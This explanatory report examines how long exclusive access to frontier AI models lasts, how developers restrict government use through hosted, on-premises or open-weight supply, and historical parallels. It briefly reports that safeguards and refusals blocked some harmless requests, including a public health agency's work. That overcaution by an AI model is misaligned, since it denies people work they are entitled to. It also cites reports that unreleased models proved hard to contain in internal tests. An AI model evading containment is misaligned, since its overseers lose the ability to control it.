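# How long exclusive access to frontier AI lasts, and whether developers' restrictions can withstand governments

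## Frontier AI and the ways access to it is limited

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached by a given date. Most frontier models are large language models, which take in text and often images, and produce text, code or actions on a computer. Training one requires enormous computing power, and only a few companies do it. Those companies mostly keep their best models on machines they control, and they limit who may use the models and for what. The US government, one of their customers, has demanded access without some of those limits.

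The term "frontier" is loose because the best models keep changing and nobody has fixed how close to them a model must come to qualify. In May 2026 RedMonk (2026), a firm of software industry analysts, described frontier models as universally proprietary. By late July a Chinese model with freely available weights ranked third in the world on independent tests, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). RedMonk's description still held at that point only if the third-ranked model does not count as frontier.

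### What weights are

A language model is a long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with a vast set of other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Training then runs through huge amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the predictions more accurate. Later rounds of training reward helpful answers and discourage harmful ones. When training stops, the developer has a file of fixed weights, and everything the model can do depends on that file.

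The file is easy to copy. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that ranked third, has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model requires the file and enough computing power, so anyone without the file must get access from someone who has it. Those who have both can also train the model further, which may stop it from refusing certain requests.

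A shortage of computing power can also limit access. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed its machines.

### Three ways to supply a model

A developer might offer its best model to a defence ministry but forbid its use for mass surveillance of the country's own people or in weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set much the same limits for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War). A developer's options for responding to a breach depend largely on where the model's weights are stored.

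The usual arrangement is hosted access. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests (prompts) and receive answers over a network. Because every prompt passes through the developer's systems, the developer can monitor it, subject to any privacy terms it has agreed to. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5 so that it could study and counter jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

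A host can also change what customers receive. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that they sometimes catch harmless requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of those safeguards.

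A developer that hosts its own model can shut off access altogether, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disagreed with the reasoning but complied by disabling both models for all customers. On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

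If the developer hosted the model, the ministry in the example would be quite dependent on it. The developer could notice repeated requests to track citizens' movements, block those requests and close the account. The ministry would also have to send its secrets to the company's servers, which it is very unlikely to accept for classified work.

For that kind of work, the developer supplies a finished copy of the model, and the ministry or its contractor runs it on systems the developer cannot reach. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which followed their quarrel over the two forbidden uses, produced an unusually detailed public account of this arrangement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts about Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users. Anthropic's role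 in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. It cannot view the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model once it is in place. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene.

Anthropic needs the department's cooperation even to improve a deployed Claude model. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, because it cannot update a deployed model as a software company updates a program. Cloud providers and the department test the replacement before the department approves it. The court described the policy that contains the two prohibitions as "a purely contractual limit".

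The developer is left with two weaker forms of influence. Any reluctance trained into the model's weights remains when they move to the classified network, and the developer can decline to supply the next version, which matters because models age within months. But the amount of reluctance to build in is negotiable. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the general commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to get the agency a usable service. Neither form of influence would help the developer detect a breach. In the example, the people in a position to notice one are the ministry's staff, its contractor and any inspectors the country's law provides.

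A developer gives up still more control by releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, because it can then no longer withdraw the model or supervise its use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines the opposite, a closed-weight model, as one whose parameters are private and which users can reach only through interfaces the developer controls. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that the phrase has a different sense here than in traditional software and refers mainly to the weights. A developer can publish the weights and still withhold the data and methods that produced them.

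Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and permitted developers anywhere to download, run and adapt the model. It could still monitor customers of its own hosted service and cut them off, but it could not control other copies because it had no way to remove files from other people's drives. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the publisher will seldom learn who has ignored it. Some users who lack the hardware rent access to a copy from a hosting company, which can monitor them and cut them off regardless of what the original developer wants.

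With an open-weight model, the ministry would not have to negotiate with a supplier. It could copy the weights onto its classified network, and its engineers could retrain the model if it refused to help with surveillance.

### Who holds frontier capability in December 2026

Three American companies lead: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google with Gemini 4 Neon. All three models date from November. They rank in that order on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, which combines tests of office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Astra behind only Fable 5.2, and a day later its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Neon third with 61 points.

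Positions on the index can change within a day. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with the leader on 58 points and Google's highest-scoring model on 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next day Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60 and which Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented as the company's strongest model. Google had presumably been building it before 27 October, but the earlier ranking covered only the models Google was selling.

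The leading open-weight models are Chinese. The best is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December it was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

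Rankings of this kind leave out the most capable models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. People in and around the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would be the tightest possible restriction because the developer would be the sole user. Even this would not guarantee control, since Mills's sources also said the most advanced models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests.

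So the developer's "best model" in the ministry example means the best one it offers, and what it offers also varies by customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

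### Losing exclusivity and losing control

A model like the one in the example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether others will get the capability. A known, limited set of actors has exclusive access to a capability at a given level as long as no one else can use it at that level. Exclusive access ends when someone outside the set builds an equally capable model, copies the existing one or steals it. The developer's terms with its customers have little effect on when that happens.

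The other question is whether the holder of a capability can decide how people use it. That depends on what the contract forbids, what the model has been trained to refuse, who operates the computers it runs on, and what the law allows a government to demand.

Suppose the ministry uses the model on hosted terms and respects both prohibitions. Some months later, a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally good model, and the ministry installs it on its own network and starts a surveillance programme with it. The first developer still has full control of its own model but has lost its exclusivity, so that control no longer protects citizens from surveillance.

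This kind of exclusivity ended on 4 November 2026, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released. On the index Raschka used, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The release did not reduce Anthropic's power to set terms for Fable 5.1. An equal score on a general index does not prove that a model would do a particular military job equally well, so a ministry would want to run its own tests before switching.

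The losses can also come in the opposite order. Suppose the ministry has a copy of the model on its classified network, and nobody else has anything as good. An official then uses it for something the developer has forbidden, or the minister forces through a new contract that permits any lawful use. The developer has lost control over use but kept its exclusivity, because only it and the ministry have the capability and no rival is any closer to it. The shutdown of June 2026 was also a loss of control, although in that case the government wanted to restrict who could use the model, not expand what it could be used for. For more than two weeks Anthropic could not decide who used Fable 5, but the order did not give anyone else the weights.

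A developer can lose exclusive access to a model and the ability to enforce restrictions on its use at the same time. This happens if someone steals the weights, or if the developer lawfully publishes them.

The end of exclusive access and the end of a developer's restrictions are separate events, but the first affects a government's reasons for bringing about the second. If a developer refuses to serve a particular purpose, a ministry can switch to another model that is adequate for it. If there is no such model, the ministry has to accept the restrictions, negotiate over them or use legal force. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, raised both switching and legal force at a single meeting with Anthropic in February 2026. He told the company that his department had many other vendors, and warned that he might invoke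 the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

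## What exclusive access means and how long it has lasted

A ministry can replace a supplier's model with any other that is good enough for the job, so it mainly needs to know when a second supplier will reach that level. A ranking of the latest models is little help because it only shows who is ahead today.

### Being ahead and being alone

A developer has a lead when its best model is better than anyone else's. It can hold that lead for years if it keeps releasing better models before its rivals overtake it. Threshold exclusivity is narrower, meaning exclusive access to a fixed level of capability, such as the level needed to break into a web browser without human help. It ends once anyone else reaches that level, and the developer can't regain it by releasing a better model.

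In 2026, other developers reached capability levels that Anthropic had reached first, though Anthropic stayed at or near the front. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first AI model that could, on its own and from start to finish, build sophisticated exploits (attacks that use a flaw in software). By September the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic published that analysis and has an interest in how people see a Chinese competitor, but an outside test supports it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each by working backwards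 from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Rivals caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 even faster, after it reached its score at the start of September. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied it at 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra that week, and Google briefly took first place on the rival Artificial Analysis index. By 11 November, according to Bogaart and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. A developer can regain a lead this way with its next release, but it cannot take back published weights such as those of GLM-5.3.

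The kind of exclusivity a government should care about depends on the task. Translating intercepted messages has a roughly fixed standard, so once a second supplier meets it, the government can choose between them. When a government is trying to break into a network that an opponent defends with its own AI, having the more capable AI may matter more than reaching any particular level of capability.

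### The lag formula

Catch-up lag puts a number on threshold exclusivity. Take a follower model released on date D with score S on some test, and let T be the first date on which any closed model scored at least S. Then:

lag = D − T

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies this formula to the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had come out 3.4 months earlier, so that was the lag. The calculation covers 23 open-weight models, each of which outscored every earlier open-weight model. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

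The formula measures the lag only for scores that open-weight models have already reached, so it leaves out the best closed model at the time. When GLM-5.2 scored 51, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open-weight developers would take to reach 60. If a leading developer makes an unusually large jump, the lag will look normal until open-weight developers either match the jump or clearly fail to.

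Some estimates also keep counting after the follower's release. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind on 3 December, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64 days measure how long closed developers had that level of capability to themselves, while the 93 days measure how dated the best downloadable model had become. A running count is higher on average than the lag at release. If each new open-weight leader arrives 60 days behind and the next one comes 60 days later, it climbs from 60 to 120 days and averages 90.

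### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Any lag depends on the test used to measure it. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) cannot rank models across several years, because strong models all score near 100% on an old one and weak models all score near zero on a new one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks in a statistical model. Each AI model has one unknown number, its capability c. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty b and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is:

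1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a much more capable one should score close to 100%. A computer then searches for the values of c, b and a that best reproduce all the real scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale, because other models have scores on the benchmarks used for each. The units are arbitrary. In the edition Epoch AI used in October 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

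To estimate how much chance might affect the results, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random sample from the benchmark scores, with repeats allowed, and refits the whole index. The resulting ranges are wide. In the May 2026 edition, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap between open-weight and closed models.

Scores also change when new benchmarks and models are added to the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 edition and 147 in the May 2026 edition, though the model was the same. Scores can be safely compared only within one edition.

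### What Epoch has found

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the rating of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no closed model moved ahead until OpenAI released o1-mini.

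Epoch AI's May 2026 update estimated that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months and 8 points, with a range of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, the analysis took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better.

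The "not significantly better" test is generous because it counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the resampled versions of the index. When Epoch required the model's actual score to be higher, which is much closer to the formula above, the estimated lag rose from four months to six. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. For planning around the early months of 2026, six months is probably a better estimate than four.

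The two headline figures also don't show that the lag grew from three months to four. They come from different periods and slightly different methods, and four months is well within the uncertainty around the first estimate. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* surveyed outside data, put the general gap at four to eight months, and described it as narrowing.

Epoch reports a longer lag for cyber capability, six to seven months, based on a separate cybersecurity index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives this as the lag of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index in October 2026.

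### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI did not combine other people's benchmarks. In a study from July 2026, it ran the models itself on two kinds of hacking test.

One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI sorted them by the human experience they would normally require. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

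The other test used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI gives detailed results for a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the cyber frontier even then.

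The overall lag is therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives less weight to the cyber ranges because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. For a ministry that wants a model to work unattended, though, both failures are equally bad, so the longer lag is probably more relevant.

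The followers were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That sounds much harsher, but both findings can be right, because GLM-5.2 matched the best models of February and closed models had improved a great deal by June. In April, AISI observed some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its results do not show whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps.

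### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

Both dates in the formula are release dates, but a developer can use a model before releasing it. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. A lag counted from April leaves out almost four months in which OpenAI had some version of the model to itself, which is about as long as Epoch's average lag.

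The leader's period of exclusive access equals the gap between the two public releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. Outsiders rarely know either delay, but Mills's reporting on unreleased models far stronger than the public ones suggests that the leader's delay is now long.

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see, and thinks their developers may tune them more heavily for the public ones. If so, an index built from public scores understates the lag. The AISI study is slightly biased towards a longer lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

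Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, make the more basic objection that one set of benchmarks should not be used to measure every period, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. *How far behind is open-source AI?* concedes part of this. Its index uses tests that are hard for today's models, so the models of 2023 all score low. Their order is therefore unreliable, which makes the oldest estimates of the lag the least trustworthy.

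Cloutier and colleagues also doubt that models with equal scores are always equally useful products. DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention in January 2025, but in their view nobody did economically valuable work with it. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding jobs that built Anthropic's revenue. If they are right, open-weight models have become much better substitutes since early 2025, and the lag in months would not show this improvement.

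An average lag can also mislead, because a model can be close behind in one skill and far behind in another. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, four on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven on AISI's ranges. Kimi K3's results were more uneven. In July it ranked third in the world on general tests. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested it on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reported, but Kimi K3 trailed them by a wide margin and could not manage the hardest levels. Lags also vary outside hacking, and Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

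### Closed rivals catch up sooner

All these lags compare open-weight models with closed ones. Closed laboratories can catch up with one another much faster. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. They scored 155.3 and 155.9 points in Epoch AI's May edition, which is effectively a tie. Two weeks later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6. The best open-weight model in the table at the time, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2.

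Some leads last longer. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, no rival's released model scored higher than OpenAI's o1 for three and a half months, from 17 December 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it on 31 March 2025.

Exclusive access therefore ends in stages. Another closed laboratory is often the first to match a developer's most capable model, within weeks or a few months, so two companies then have the capability. An open-weight model follows some months later, and anyone with enough computing power can run it, though that may still take a rack of expensive machines. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

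How long a buyer waits for a substitute depends on which of these suppliers it can use. The Pentagon can buy from any American laboratory that accepts its terms, so its wait may be very short. A government that no closed laboratory will serve has to wait for an open-weight model.

### What a lag of a few months costs the follower

How much four months matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The evaluation group METR measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

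If the follower is where the leader was some months ago, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of:

2^(lag / 3.6)

For a lag of 4 months, the factor is 2^1.11, or about 2.2, so the follower can handle tasks a little under half as long as the leader's. For 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch's range for cyber capability, the factor is 2^1.81, or about 3.5. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. A follower 4 months behind them would handle tasks of about 12.5 hours, and one 6.5 months behind would handle tasks of about 7.7 hours.

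The ratio stays the same as long as the lag and the doubling time don't change, but the gap in hours keeps growing. After one more doubling, the leader would be at 54 hours and the first follower at 25, which would widen the gap from 14.5 hours to 29.

This calculation assumes that a lag measured on one test carries over to another, which the uneven results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give good reason to doubt. A model 4 months behind on a general index could be 7 months behind on long software tasks. The calculation also assumes that the frontier moved at a steady pace throughout the lag. The doubling time of 3.6 months may also hold only for certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. If the doubling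 time were 7 months, a model 4 months behind could complete tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's.

A follower's shorter time horizon only matters for jobs longer than that horizon. Suppose the ministry has a software job that would take a skilled person ten hours, and it can accept a 50% success rate because its staff can check the result and try again. The follower with a 12.5-hour horizon is already a substitute, and at METR's pace the one at 7.7 hours would become one in about six weeks.

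## Discoveries that others make for themselves

A follower can close a gap of a few months by stealing the leader's files or by training its own model on the leader's answers, and the leader can partly defend itself against both. The leader can do much less about independent rediscovery, in which someone outside the exclusive group reaches the same result through their own research, without the group's documents, files or model outputs. Rediscovery still counts as independent if the follower has heard of the leader's success, though the news may help.

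### Possibility, idea and recipe

How much a follower gains depends on what it has learned. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Far fewer people knew the idea behind the plutonium bomb, which was to surround a ball of plutonium with explosives and squeeze it until a chain reaction started. Only people inside the project knew the exact dimensions, materials and manufacturing methods.

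Someone who knows only that a result is possible still has to work out how to achieve it, but can spend money on the search with less fear of wasting it. Knowing the idea behind the result rules out most of the wrong approaches. Someone who has the full method only has to carry it out, but that can still be slow, because a bomb needs uranium and a frontier model needs a great deal of computing power. An AI developer reveals that a result is possible as soon as it sells a model, since customers can see what the model does.

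### Why knowledge is hard to keep

The usual argument that nobody can keep a technical advance to themselves for long has three premises: rivals are already working on the same problem, one group's success shows the others that a solution exists, and researchers spread ideas when they publish, talk and change jobs. If all three are true, others will probably make the same discovery eventually, but the argument doesn't establish whether that will take four months or twenty years.

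Historians can date some secret discoveries and the later discoveries that matched them. These cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because historians don't know about secrets that their holders never disclosed and nobody else ever matched.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted four years and six weeks.

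Some of the people closest to the work had predicted this fairly accurately. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised that any nation with good technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. A committee of project scientists under James Franck made a similar estimate in June 1945. But General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years.

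Later official forecasts were worse than those of Bush, Conant and Franck. A US intelligence paper from mid-1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. According to the CIA, analysts repeated the projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test ended the US monopoly. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, describes a paper that still gave mid-1953 about three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

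The forecasters had consulted geologists, and obtaining uranium was a real obstacle. According to a review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet Union overcame it by taking uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and using prison labour to mine new deposits in Central Asia.

Rivals had been working on the same problem. Time reported that two RAND Corporation researchers, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, had gone through Soviet scientific journals and concluded that Soviet atomic work began at about the same time as American work. Germany was also working on it but did not come close to building a bomb. Houghton recounts that American intelligence had believed the German project was well ahead, and learned in 1944 that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war.

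The American atomic bomb seems to have influenced Soviet budgets more than Soviet physics. Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project from their spies before the first test, but Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on Holloway, says they felt no urgency to speed up their own work. After Hiroshima, Stalin authorised a crash programme whose scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, could have anything he asked for.

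Ideas also travelled with people, despite exceptional security. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Groves's men tapped phones and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. One of the spies there, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied so much detail that Kurchatov chose to follow the American route. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he proposed promising lines of research in meetings and seminars. Many Soviet physicists therefore received the ideas without the stolen details and did the work themselves.

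The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spies saved the Soviet Union about two years. Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, and Soviet designers tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951. Without espionage, the American monopoly would probably have lasted about six or seven years, far short of the twenty Groves predicted.

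Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb, even though it started with better knowledge. About two dozen scientists from its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, but the United States ended cooperation in 1946, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. Britain knew most of how to build one, but progress was slower because its government had less to spend and did not decide to go ahead until January 1947.

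### Public-key cryptography

The atomic case involves both rediscovery and theft. Public-key cryptography is a better test of rediscovery alone, because the people who rediscovered it did not know it already existed.

In traditional encryption, sender and receiver share a secret key, which somebody has to deliver safely first. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proved that a shared secret key was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could give out the means of encrypting a message without giving away the means of reading it. But his proof relied on look-up tables far too large to build, so GCHQ still had no practical way to do this.

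It took almost four more years to find one. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, wrote up a method based on two large prime numbers, p and q. The receiver publishes their product, N, and keeps the primes secret. The sender turns the message into a number m, smaller than N, and calculates:

c = the remainder when m^N is divided by N

With p = 3 and q = 5, N is 15. To send the message 2, the sender calculates 2^15, which is 32,768, divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, 8. To undo this, the receiver needs a number d for which N × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Here (p − 1)(q − 1) is 8, and d = 7 works. The receiver calculates 8^7, divides by 15 and gets a remainder of 2, the original message. Finding d requires the two primes. Anyone can factor 15, but no known method on an ordinary computer can factor a product of primes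 hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time.

Early in 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

Outside the agency, Ralph Merkle began working on the same problem as a student at Berkeley in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea in November 1976, along with a key-agreement method like Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found the encryption method now known as RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of it. GCHQ therefore had Ellis's idea to itself for nearly seven years, Williamson's method for under three, and Cocks's for about three and a half. (It had shared the work with its American counterpart, so "to itself" is slightly generous.)

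These researchers had no proof that a solution existed and no leaked hints. They faced much the same problem as GCHQ because computer networks were growing. They took five months to get from the idea to a working method, while GCHQ took three years and ten months. The difference in a single comparison could easily be luck, but publication did expose many more mathematicians to the problem.

GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It had kept the work secret for almost 28 years, although the idea had been in print for the last 21 of them. If the second group had also worked for an intelligence agency, GCHQ might never have learned that others had made the same discovery.

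### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The release showed that such a model was possible, and OpenAI revealed part of the idea behind it the same day by explaining that o1 did better with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and with more time to think. OpenAI withheld the details of how it built the model. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons for doing so.

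DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper that described the training. R1 scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released on 17 December 2024.

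On that one test, the lag was about 34 days from the December release, but 130 days is the better figure for the method. OpenAI's private head start was longer, since press reports of the project that apparently led to o1 date from November 2023, 14 months before R1.

DeepSeek had not started from nothing in September. In February 2024 it had published the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program checks them, and each answer gets a score relative to the group:

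advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Repeating this over many problems taught the model to work at length and check its work, without anyone writing out the reasoning for it to imitate.

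OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which would make R1 partly a copy. But the February paper shows that DeepSeek was already working on the problem. Within days of DeepSeek publishing its recipe, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small model playing an arithmetic game, for about $30 of computing.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

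By 2026 AI models were making discoveries that an agency like GCHQ would once have kept to itself. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on the digital signature scheme HAWK and one on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

The next findings did affect systems in use. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately since the summer with the administration, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The companies said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they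 plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public learned of this on 2 December. US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should resist future quantum computers.

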